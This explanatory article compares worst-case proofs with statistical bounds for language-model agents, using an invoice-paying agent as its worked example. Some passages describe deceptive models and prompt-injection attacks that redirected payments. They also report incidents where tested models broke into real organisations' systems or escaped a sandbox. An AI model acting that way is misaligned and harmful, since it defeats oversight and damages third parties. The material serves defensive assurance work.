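# Worst-Case and Probabilistic Models of Language Model Behavior in Agent Assurance

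## What must be shown about an agent, and two ways to describe its model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, but when software acts on that text to move money or delete files, a bad output can cause harm, sometimes irreversibly. Agent assurance means giving people who did not build the agent good reasons to believe that it will not cause certain harms, or will cause them only rarely.

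Any assurance argument has to describe the agent's model. Engineers can read the software around the model and reason about it line by line, but the model itself is billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them what it will output in every situation. People who write these arguments therefore use one of two simplified descriptions. They can assume nothing about the model and show that no harm follows even if it outputs the worst thing possible. Or they can treat it as a source of random outputs, run the agent many times, and estimate how often the agent does harm.

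### How an agent works

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model (LLM) agent as a system that takes instructions from people, reasons and plans over several steps, and acts on the world through tools or machinery. A tool here is a function the model can request by name, such as a web search or a bank transfer. The scaffold is the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, reads its outputs and carries out its tool calls.

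The model and the scaffold work in a loop. The scaffold first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, the task, and a list of the tools. Given a context c, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the output is complete. This process defines a probability distribution over whole outputs, P(y | c), and the completed output y is a single draw from it. The scaffold then parses y for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as pay(payee, amount). If it finds one, it runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call, or when it reaches the scaffold's step limit.

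A run is one complete trip through this loop on one task, including all its outputs and tool calls. Safety claims are claims about runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property as a logical formula that a finite sequence of actions and states either satisfies or does not. For example, each run either satisfies or violates the property "No money goes to a stranger at any step."

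Because every result goes back into the context, one differently sampled token early in a run can change everything after it. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much runs of the same agent on the same task differ. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the models. Yagubyan left the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, at 1.0, the default for most providers. On a scale where 1 means identical, runs scored 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments supplied. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

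Most of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next for a lookup that ignored capitals. Failure was associated with variation in which tools the agent called, but not with variation in the arguments. This finding may not apply to an agent that makes payments, because the payee and the amount are arguments.

The final result can also vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), several agents repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. The share of tasks whose result changed between repeats ranged from 18% for the model labelled GPT-Sol to 46% for the one labelled Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet succeeded at least once on 24 and every time on only 12, so a single success on one of those 24 would not have shown whether it succeeded every time. Two runs can also reach the same result by different paths, so *Towards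 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of outcome and consistency of path separately. An auditor may care about the path even when every outcome is acceptable.

### Nondeterminism and randomness

Writers on AI often call this variation "nondeterminism", but the word has an older and narrower meaning in computer science. A random process, such as rolling a fair die, has a probability for each possible next step. A nondeterministic process has only a set of possible next steps, as with a keypad on which a visitor we know nothing about may type any four digits. Rabin and Scott introduced a nondeterministic machine in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) and warned that it was "not a probabilistic machine but rather a machine with many choices". The two descriptions of the model differ in whether they include probabilities.

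Without probabilities, we can't say that a system usually works, only whether some or all of its possible sequences of choices end well. Rabin and Scott's machine accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to success. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) traces the opposite convention to a small programming language that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1975, in which a program is correct only if every possible execution gives the required result. One of Dijkstra's examples finds the point where a function is highest. If two points tie, the program may keep either, so a proof of correctness has to cover both. Computer scientists later called the first convention angelic and the second, which worst-case arguments about agents use, demonic.

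In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the idea directly to a model. They formally describe the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of the permitted type at every step. Verification tools call this "havoc"; a plainer name is an arbitrary model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends much the same division of labor, in which the LLM is an "untrusted proposer" and deterministic, checkable software decides what to execute.

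An arbitrary model is different from a model that outputs text uniformly at random, though the two are easy to confuse. Uniformly random text would almost never form a valid order to pay a particular criminal, whereas an arbitrary model may issue that order at the first step of every run. Nobody believes that real models behave this way, but assuming an arbitrary model means that the proof uses no facts about the model's tendencies. The proof therefore still holds if those tendencies change, or if an attacker changes them by planting instructions in the agent's input.

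One description can also include both random steps and open choices. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for reasoning about programs that contain both.

### Two forms of guarantee

Write H(x, y) = 1 if a run on task x, with the sequence of model outputs y, contains the harmful action, and H(x, y) = 0 if it does not. (To keep the notation short, suppose that x and y settle everything else about the run, including what the tools return.) A worst-case guarantee then has this form:

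> For every task x and every output sequence y, H(x, y) = 0.

A statistical guarantee needs two more things. One is a test distribution D, the mix of tasks, inputs and settings from which the test runs come. The other is the failure rate, the probability that H(x, y) = 1 when the task comes from D and the outputs come from the model. The guarantee is:

> With 95% confidence, the failure rate on D is at most p.

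An agent's failure rate depends on chance in both the tasks it is given and the outputs the model samples. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that, on the 87-task set, Sonnet's scores varied more between tasks (a variance of 0.143) than between repeats of the same task (0.040), so differences between repeats made up a little over a fifth of the total variance. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, would reduce the variance between repeats, but the agent would still get some tasks that are harder than others.

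The guarantee also contains two percentages that are easy to run together. The failure rate is a frequency in the world. At 20 runs a day, a rate of 1% means one harmful run every five days on average, whether or not anybody has measured it. The 95% belongs to the measurement. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 2%. One team tests it and computes a bound of 3%. Another team repeats the test with fresh runs, happens to see fewer failures, and computes a bound of 1.5%, which is wrong. A 95% upper confidence bound comes from a rule that lands on or above the true rate in at least 95% of such repetitions. A team that wants 99% confidence from the same results has to quote a larger p, and the agent is exactly as safe as it was before. Bensalem and colleagues cite a notation that keeps the two apart, in which a requirement holds with probability at least p, and with confidence 1 − δ, over windows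 of k steps. (There p is the chance of good behavior, so higher is better.)

The choice of D matters too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports two separate campaigns with Sonnet under the same configuration. In one, 25.3% of the 87 tasks gave varying results. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 46.0% did. A random draw of 50 would have contained about 13 varying tasks, but these 50 contained 23. Either the 50 were an unusual selection or something else differed between the campaigns. In either case, a rate for Sonnet means very little unless the tasks are specified.

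For any one harm, a worst-case guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one. Once a run's randomness is settled, its outputs are one particular sequence y. The guarantee covers every sequence, so every run is harmless and the failure rate is zero on any D. Moon and Varshney use this step to apply their theorem to random models. A low failure rate on D does not imply a worst-case guarantee, because the agent can still do harm on an unlucky draw. Even a rate of exactly zero on D would leave open what happens on tasks that D never contains.

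Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the scenarios they cover. Empirical guarantees hold for tested inputs, distributional ones for a stated distribution of inputs, and universal ones, which rank highest, for every possible action. The ranking is fair when the harm is fixed, but it does not account for which harms each kind of guarantee can address, and considering that can reverse the order. Moon and Varshney point out that their own method cannot address properties such as truthfulness, which depend on what the model's words mean. Other researchers use the word "guarantee" more loosely. Bensalem and colleagues reserve it for bounds on a probability, so it helps to check which kind an author means.

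Neither form requires the agent to be useful, so an agent that refuses every task is perfectly safe by either. Dantas and colleagues therefore favor a measure that counts only the tasks an agent completes both correctly and safely. They report one study of agents that handle transactions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks met that standard, even though 94% of unsafe actions were blocked.

### An agent that pays invoices

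Companies have begun to let agents pay bills. In October 2026, the payment firms BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a pilot in which agents start and complete invoice payments through suppliers' websites. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as the first live pilot of its kind. The buyer still approves the invoices, according to *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (Radar Digital, 2026).

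A company might let its agent judge whether an invoice should be paid. The agent handles 20 invoices a day, one per run. It can read the invoice and the emails that came with it, look up past orders, and call pay(payee, amount). The company keeps a register of payees and their bank accounts, which only its staff can edit. Before each payment, the scaffold checks that the payee is on the register, the amount is at most £1,000, and fewer than 20 payments have gone out that day. If any check fails, it refuses the call. These checks limit the agent's payments to £20,000 a day.

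The two harms that matter here are payment to an unregistered payee (harm A) and payment of a forged or duplicate invoice in a registered payee's name (harm B).

False invoices in a real supplier's name are a common kind of fraud. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in early August. The senders posed as top executives, forwarded fake invoices in the name of the software company ServiceNow, and told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The imaginary company's scaffold would refuse a payment of that size, or any transfer to a fraudster's own unregistered account. But a £640 invoice in a registered supplier's name, payable to the account on file, would pass every check. It might come from a dishonest employee of the supplier or from someone who has taken over the supplier's account, or it might be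 a duplicate sent with no intent to defraud.

The scaffold can rule out harm A completely, provided that the agent has no other route to the bank and cannot edit the register. If the model's output contains no valid call to pay, no money moves. If it contains one, the scaffold looks up the payee and blocks the payment if the payee is not on the register. These cases cover every possible output at every step, so the worst-case guarantee holds.

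The same reasoning fails for harm B. The register could be the same on two mornings, with no payments yet sent on either. On one, a genuine £640 invoice arrives from a registered paper supplier. On the other, the £640 invoice is a forgery. Both times the model outputs the same call, to pay that supplier £640. The scaffold's checks depend only on the call and the scaffold's own records, which are identical on both mornings, so it must give the same answer twice. If it refuses, it rejects a genuine bill, and if it allows the payment, harm B occurs. A scaffold that still pays genuine bills therefore cannot exclude harm B. The worst-case guarantee for B is false, not just hard to prove, because an arbitrary model may output that call on the morning of the forgery.

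Extra checks would narrow the gap but not close it. For example, the scaffold could block a second payment for the same invoice number, but a second bill for the same delivery under a new number would still pass this check. Whether the company ever pays such a bill depends on how many arrive and what the model outputs after reading them.

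## Proofs that hold whatever the model outputs

The invoice agent's scaffold allows at most 20 payments a day, each of at most £1,000, so the agent cannot pay out more than £20,000 in a day, whatever the model outputs. The published worst-case proofs about agents are longer than this one, but most follow the same plan.

### A proof of the daily cap

Let n be the number of payments sent so far today and s their total in pounds. The model may return anything, and after each output the scaffold sends either one payment or none. We want to show that s never exceeds 20,000.

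The obvious plan is to show that s ≤ 20,000 holds at the start of the day and that no step can break it. This plan fails. Suppose s = 19,500 and n = 3. The checks would let another £1,000 through, and the total would reach £20,500. Of course, three payments of at most £1,000 cannot add up to £19,500, so this state never arises. But nothing in the statement "s ≤ 20,000" excludes it. We need a stronger invariant, one that ties the total to the count:

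> n ≤ 20 and s ≤ 1,000 × n.

- At the start of the day n and s are both 0, so the invariant holds.
- If the output contains no valid call to pay, or a call that fails a check, n and s do not change and the invariant still holds.
- If the call passes the checks, then n was below 20 and the amount a is at most 1,000. The new count is n + 1, which is at most 20. The new total is s + a, which is at most 1,000 × n + 1,000 = 1,000 × (n + 1).

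Every possible output falls under one of the last two cases, so the invariant holds after every step. Therefore, s ≤ 1,000 × 20 = 20,000.

The proof also relies on two facts about the scaffold. First, it handles calls one at a time. If two runs overlap, both can read n = 19 and pass the check, and the company makes 21 payments. Second, it updates n and s before it contacts the bank. If it waits for a confirmation that never arrives, a payment may have gone out that n does not include. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents' permissions, with a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The paper's formal results explicitly assume one call at a time, and the core deducts from an agent's quota before the tool runs. A failed call therefore still uses up quota, but the limit remains sound.

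Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, prove a similar cap using a different method. Their system keeps a running total of the day's transfers and compares it directly with a limit of 500. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, rejects any transfer that would take the total past the limit. The proof requires that amounts are never negative, since a "transfer" of −400 would lower the total and make room for more. The invoice agent avoids this problem because its count goes up whatever the amount. Under a second invariant, the limit can differ from 500 only if the agent has a privilege level of at least 10, and the agent starts at level 1.

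Wu and colleagues tried two attacks: splitting a large transfer into small ones and raising the limit. A conventional rule checker that checked each transfer separately was 50% accurate with four of the five models that completed the test. A language model acting as judge scored between 43% and 100%, depending on the model. The solver scored 100% with all five, as the proof predicts. Wu and colleagues offer these runs as illustrations, not as a benchmark.

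### From a description of the scaffold to its code

The proof of the cap represents the scaffold with two numbers. A real scaffold has a database, a parser, logs and error handling, and the proof is of little use if the code behaves differently. Programmers address this problem with refinement, a proof that every step of a detailed system matches a permitted step of a simpler one.

Moon and Varshney use refinement in containment verification, their name for proving that the scaffold's safety properties hold for any model. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The procedure that represents the model has no body for the verifier to inspect, so the proof has to cover every value of the procedure's return type, Action.

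They describe the scaffold as two machines. The abstract machine is a short specification, and the concrete machine follows the actual program. In each, a step starts from a state s, takes an action a from the model, and produces an event e and a new state s′. An event is an effect on the outside world, or "no effect" if the scaffold rejects the action. A safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

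- Their initial states match.
- Whenever their states match and the concrete machine takes a step on some action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a matching new state.
- Whenever the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

For the invoice agent, the abstract state would be the pair (n, s), and the concrete state would include the table of payments. The two states match when the table has n rows for today and the amounts in those rows add up to s.

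The soundness theorem then has two assumptions:

> Suppose every step of the abstract machine satisfies its policy under every sequence of actions, and the concrete machine refines the abstract one. Then every step of the concrete machine satisfies its policy, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts with any sequence of concrete steps. By refinement, each concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action. The first assumption covers all sequences of actions, so every one of these abstract steps is safe. The last refinement condition then implies that the concrete steps are safe too.

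Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy only lets an agent read files under a chosen folder, call tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and then compiled the verified code to Python.

Moon and Varshney write that users still have to trust the policy, the definitions of "matching", Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns raw model output into an Action. Users also have to trust that the agent has no other way to affect the world. The theorem is about the concrete machine, not the running Python, so it leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. When Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded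 only permitted events, but the test covers only the actions they tried.

The policy deserves the closest reading, because a verifier can't tell whether a rule expresses what its writer wanted. The rule about files, as proved, requires only that the path begin with the name of the permitted folder. The path /work/../payroll begins with /work but leads to a different folder, so the rule is adequate only if some other code resolves such paths first. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, prove a stricter rule for their own scaffold, under which a file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders. They list what each theorem depends on, and for this one they caution that the proof concerns the text of the path and that the software checks symbolic links (files that redirect to other files) only at run time.

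A policy can also be true only because there is nothing for it to apply to. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications from a template. One of their example agents reads documents from an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the specification-writing model could see the agent's source code, it left the tool-call field empty at every step. Dafny then proved that every tool call in the empty list was on the approved list. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks, although it did not restrict which documents the agent could read. Without access to the source code, the model used the tool-call field to stand for documents, so the proved policy did restrict them.

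### Why the result survives a change of model

In the soundness theorem, "whatever chooses the actions" means any function from the history so far to the next action. A new model is a different function. A hostile prompt changes the history and may change the actions, but the proof also covers the new sequence of actions. It covers a deceptive model that behaves well for a thousand runs and then changes course, even if that model knows the proof. Wu and colleagues assume that the adversary is the model itself and that it has full knowledge of the rules and of how the solver applies them.

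The argument extends to agents that write and run their own programs. *Language-Based Agent Control* treats the model as an arbitrary function that returns a program. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proves that whatever a programming language's type system guarantees for ordinary programs, it also guarantees for programs that call such a function. (A type system is the set of rules by which a compiler rejects faulty programs before they run.)

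A company can therefore replace the invoice agent's model without proving the cap again, but it needs to redo the proof if it adds a tool or rewrites the payment code.

Ignoring everything known about the model can make a system less useful. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an arbitrary agent could break a contract during every call, so a system that assumes the worst can never authorize one. Enforcing ordinary rules usually limits the system less. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade on τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Agents with a guard whose decision procedure had been verified in Lean made none. The guard also gave the model feedback on refused calls, and the task success rate did not change significantly.

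### Effects that bypass the interface

Moon and Varshney use the term effect exclusivity for the assumption that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* traces this idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to go through the check that governs it.

Suppose an engineer gives the invoice agent a web browser so it can download missing invoices, and one supplier's website has the company's credit card on file. The agent can now pay that supplier by clicking a button, without a call to pay going through the scaffold. The proof of the cap is still correct, since s counts only the payments the scaffold sends, but the company can lose more than £20,000 in a day.

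The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", proving that the agent takes only permitted actions guarantees almost nothing about what happens to the computer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) handles such commands by running each one in an isolated copy of the system, observing its effects, and making worst-case assumptions about how data moved between files.

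Exclusivity can fail without anybody noticing. In 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which its models attacked fictional targets, on machines that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the machines connected without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing, and that models broke into the systems of real organizations. In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment that covered a fourth incident. It criticized the models' conduct as reckless, but also concluded that the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. Nobody had claimed a proof about these environments, but even a flawless proof about the software that handled the models' tool calls would not have helped if it assumed the machines were offline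 and nobody checked the network.

The July report contrasts these incidents with one at OpenAI, whose models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. That incident bears on Moon and Varshney's claim that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it rests on a property of ordinary code. The claim is true of the theorem, but the assumption of exclusivity might weaken, because a strong model can escape through a flaw that a weak one would never find. Moon and Varshney exclude operating system flaws from their theorem and recommend a sandbox around the verified code, but the OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox.

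### Proofs about what influences an agent

An invariant like the cap limits what an agent does but not what influences it. A company may also want a guarantee that its bank balance doesn't affect what the agent writes to outsiders. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves guarantees of this kind for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and Lean checks the proofs. Values in LLMbda carry labels such as "secret" and "untrusted". Anything a program computes from a labelled value inherits the label, and so does the conversation with the model once the value enters it. Tools can test labels before they act, so a payment tool can refuse an amount that came from an untrusted web page.

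Label tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system. A program might set a variable called rich to "true" and change it to "false" only if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable "secret" only when that change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the program can send an email that depends on it and reveals that the balance isn't low. LLMbda stops a run when secret data would decide whether the program alters a public conversation.

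They prove noninterference, which means that if two starting points differ only in data an observer may not see, the observer cannot tell from the results which one was real. For a deterministic program, we can check this by comparing the two outputs. A language model's outputs vary from run to run even when the secret stays the same, so requiring identical outputs would not work.

A useful theorem has to compare the probabilities of outputs, because comparing only the sets of possible outputs, in the spirit of the arbitrary model, is too weak. Suppose an agent ends its emails with "Regards" or "Best wishes". When the balance is low it uses each half the time, and when the balance is high it uses "Regards" 90% of the time. Both endings are possible in both cases, so the sets are identical, but anyone who receives a few dozen emails can guess the balance from how often each ending appears.

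Garby and colleagues prove the result for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes and the agent then runs. They assume nothing about which outputs the model is more likely to produce, so the result is not statistical, and no one has to test the model or estimate anything.

The exact statement has to allow for runs that never finish, either because they loop forever or because a label check stops them. Let μ and ν give the probability of each result, as the observer sees it, from the two starting points. Each adds up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability that the run does not finish. The theorem is that μ and ν are compatible:

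> There is an ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result.

If all runs finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both equal ω and therefore each other. Otherwise they can differ, but their statistical distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. With probabilities of 4% and 6%, for example, the distance is at most 5%. A leak of this size can grow if an attacker can repeat it. CaMeL's retry loop ran outside its label tracking, so a program could retry repeatedly and extract a secret one bit at a time.

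Garby and colleagues also prove that the Lean program that calls the model produces results with the probabilities in the theory. They assume that each response is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. A provider that switched models halfway through a run would violate that assumption. The proof of the daily cap does not rely on it, and would hold even if every response depended on all the others.

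### Harm done by permitted actions

Strict labels would stop the invoice agent from paying any amount it read from an invoice. LLMbda therefore has a command, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A further theorem shows that endorsing data cannot weaken the protection of secrets. However, endorsing data can let an attacker's data reach a payment.

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs across three models, both by the same method. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the endorse command, this attack fails, but so do legitimate tasks of the same form. When there was no attack, removing the command reduced one model's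 completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48.

The invoice agent has the same weakness. It could pay 20 forged invoices of £1,000 each in one day, all in the names of registered suppliers, and still satisfy the invariant at every step. The cap limits the loss but does not make forgeries less likely to succeed. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge of their own system, proving that no action breaks the stated rules does not prove that every action is safe.

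Because of this gap, Moon and Varshney's ranking, with universal guarantees above distributional ones, holds only when we compare them by scenarios. To compare them by properties instead, write P for the set of properties that a guarantee can be about. Containment verification handles conditions on actions, events and the system's state. Statistical testing can handle those too, because a tester can count the runs that violate them. It can also handle anything else that a reviewer is able to judge from the record of a run, such as whether the agent paid a forged invoice. The order is then reversed:

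> P(Universal) ⊆ P(Distributional).

In Moon and Varshney's table of methods, the distributional level lists ways of training or adjusting a model, such as learning from human feedback, which do not by themselves produce a bound. The paper cites three tools that do compute bounds, BEAVER, C³LLM and Lumos, but leaves them out of the table. BEAVER, for example, bounds how often a model leaks personal data or writes insecure code.

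A test can cover scenarios that a universal guarantee does not. The guarantee covers every action at the modeled interface but nothing outside it, while a test of the deployed agent involves the real parser, network and browser. For example, the proof of the cap does not cover a payment made through the supplier's website, but testers could catch one by comparing the company's card statements with the scaffold's records.

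## Splitting a safety claim into parts that do and do not depend on the model

"The agent pays our bills safely" combines several claims. A company can prove who the agent is able to pay, but it has to run tests to learn how often the agent pays a forged bill. If it tests everything together, it uses some test runs on harms that its scaffold already prevents. A company that proves whatever is easiest to prove may overlook what the proof doesn't cover.

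### The procedure

1. Write the claim as a property of runs, so that someone with a full record of the run and the facts about the invoice could decide whether it holds. If the claim joins several conditions with "and", separate them. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, do this with an AI system's objectives: one condition covers helpfulness, another covers harmlessness, and the system fails if it breaks either.
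2. Replace the model with an arbitrary one and try to prove the claim.
3. If the proof fails, look for a counterexample, meaning a particular sequence of outputs that breaks the claim. There may not be one. The proof that relied on "s ≤ 20,000" failed only because its invariant was too weak.
4. If there is a counterexample, either change the scaffold so that it can't happen, or write down the weakest assumption about the model that excludes it.
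5. Repeat until the proof succeeds under the recorded assumptions. Those assumptions are what testers have to measure.

The word "weakest" has an exact meaning here. Let S be the scaffold and P the claim. An assumption A is the weakest one if, for every model M:

> M satisfies A if and only if S running with M satisfies P.

The "only if" half makes A sufficient for safety. The "if" half makes it necessary, so that testers don't count harmless mistakes as failures.

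For the forged invoice, the weakest sufficient assumption is that, given a forged invoice, the model never outputs a call to pay that passes the scaffold's checks. Assuming that the model never tries to pay a forged invoice would also be sufficient, but it is stronger than necessary. If the forgery asks for £5,000 and the model tries to pay it in one call, the scaffold refuses and no harm follows. Suppose testers give the agent 500 forged invoices and it makes one attempt to pay on 12 of them, 7 times for more than £1,000. The model violates the stronger assumption in 2.4% of the runs, but money leaves the account in only 1%, because the scaffold refuses the 7 larger payments.

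### Computing the weakest assumption

For some systems, software can work out the assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading, and an ordinary controller steers by those estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

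They first checked that the system is safe when every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller. Then they let the estimates take any value and worked backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state in which the network could no longer prevent harm. The weakest assumption consists of the sequences of estimates that can never lead to a marked state. With three zones for distance and three for heading, the controller and aircraft together had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 distance zones, these numbers rose to 92,709 and 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

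The network can satisfy the assumption without being accurate. Suppose the aircraft is right of center and pointing right, so only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left. One of them, "right of center, pointing straight ahead", is wrong but harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned cases like this into rules that a tester can apply to a single image. These rules are somewhat stricter than the assumption, which concerns whole sequences.

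A tester who knows the aircraft's true position can check a rule that mentions it, but the deployed system can't, because it has only the network's estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed an assumption that mentions only the estimates. This assumption is more restrictive, because it has to exclude any sequence of estimates that would be unsafe for some possible true position, but a monitor can check it during operation and stop the system at the first violation.

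With the monitor in place, the safety claim holds for any network, provided that the models of the controller and aircraft are right and that stopping is safe. How often the monitor stops the aircraft still depends on the network, and was estimated from the network's outputs on 11,108 images. The probability of a stop approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. According to the published probabilities, the network was correct 96% of the time when the aircraft was centered but only 32% of the time when it was left of center, so a single accuracy figure would be misleading.

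The invoice agent's scaffold can't recognize a forgery either, so the assumption about forgeries can't serve as a monitor. It can still guide testers, who know which of their test invoices are forged.

### The claims about the invoice agent

| Claim | Proof with an arbitrary model | Counterexample | Scaffold change, or weakest assumption about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payee:** every payment goes to a registered payee | Succeeds | None | None needed |
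| **Amount limit:** no payment exceeds £1,000 | Succeeds | None | None needed |
| **Daily total:** payments stay within £20,000 a day | Succeeds | None | None needed |
| **Amount owed:** the agent never pays more than the invoice's total | Fails | The model pays £900 on a £90 bill | Change: the scaffold reads the total from an electronic invoice and caps what the run can pay |
| **Forged invoice:** the agent never pays a forged or duplicate invoice | Fails | The model pays the £640 forgery | Assumption: given such an invoice, the model never outputs a call to pay that passes the checks |
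| **Task completed:** the agent pays every genuine invoice that is within the limits | Fails | The model never calls pay | Assumption: given such an invoice, the model outputs the right calls before the step limit |
| **Truthful report:** everything the agent tells the user is true | Fails | The model pays nobody and writes "Paid" | Change: the scaffold lists the payments from its own log. Assumption: everything else the model writes is true |

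"None needed" refers only to assumptions about the model. The first three rows still rely on the assumption that the agent cannot edit the register or reach the bank another way, which testing the model could not confirm. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example where an agent must keep refunds within an authorized limit. That example relies on the assumption that a separate policy service supplies valid authorization information.

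The row about completing tasks needs the phrase "within the limits". Without it, the claim would cover a genuine bill for £1,500 that has to go out in one payment, which the scaffold refuses whatever the model outputs. No assumption about the model could make that claim true, so the engineer would have to change either the claim or the limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues also allow for this case, since their weakest assumption can be empty, meaning that no behavior of the network satisfies it.

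### Why some claims depend on the model

A scaffold can enforce a rule if it has all the information the rule depends on before the action takes effect, and if blocking the action is enough to prevent a violation. This covers most rules about types of action, their arguments and earlier actions. The call contains the type and the arguments, and the scaffold can record earlier actions. For example, it can enforce "never pay the same supplier twice in an hour" by storing the supplier and time of each payment.

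Claims about meaning or truth usually fail this condition. The argument about the two £640 invoices can be extended to other claims by finding two situations that the scaffold cannot distinguish, where the same output is harmless in one and harmful in the other. For example, "The paper arrived on Tuesday" may be true one week and false the next.

Claims about intent are harder still to judge, because a mistaken overpayment and a deliberate one can leave exactly the same record. Even a tester with the full record may be unable to tell whether the claim "the agent never overpays on purpose" is true, so a claim about overpayments is better.

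Usefulness is also hard to specify. Villa and colleagues argue that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition in a general-purpose system. In their example, a user asks about their next meeting and is told that it is "the one which follows your current meeting". The answer is true but unhelpful, so a claim about truthfulness alone would not rule it out.

Task completion depends on the model because the scaffold can refuse a bad payment but cannot pay a bill until the model requests it. An arbitrary model may never output a payment request. An engineer can still prove that success is possible in the angelic sense, meaning that for every genuine invoice within the limits, some sequence of model outputs gets it paid. This proof rules out a scaffold that is safe only because it refuses everything.

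*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. It describes an agent's workflow as a series of steps, each with starting conditions that must hold before it and final conditions that it should establish. The assumption, called LLMExec, is that whenever a step's starting conditions hold, the model *can* produce a result that meets its final conditions. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish what each later step needs.

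"Can" is a weak claim here, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues therefore separately examine whether each step in recorded runs did what it should, using code where possible and a language model as judge elsewhere. In tests on software engineering and on questions about AI papers, workflows that passed the Lean check outperformed those that failed it by an average of 11.94%. This suggests the check finds real defects, but it does not give the failure rate of any particular workflow.

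### Moving a claim by changing the scaffold

The forged invoice can't become harmless by proof alone, but the company can prove something close to what it wants. Suppose warehouse staff record each delivery, with its supplier and price, in a database that the agent cannot edit. The scaffold now requires every call to pay to cite a delivery. It checks that the payee and amount match, and then marks the delivery as paid. With an arbitrary model, we can now prove:

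> Every payment matches a recorded delivery, and the company never pays for the same delivery twice.

The scaffold now rejects a second bill for the same paper, even if it has a new invoice number. The original claim about forgeries is still false for an arbitrary model, because a forged £640 bill could arrive while a genuine £640 delivery from the same supplier awaits payment. But the money would go to a supplier that the company really owes, and the scaffold would reject the genuine bill when it came. However, the company can't use this agent to pay for electricity, because nobody records its delivery, and the proof's usefulness now depends on the warehouse staff's records.

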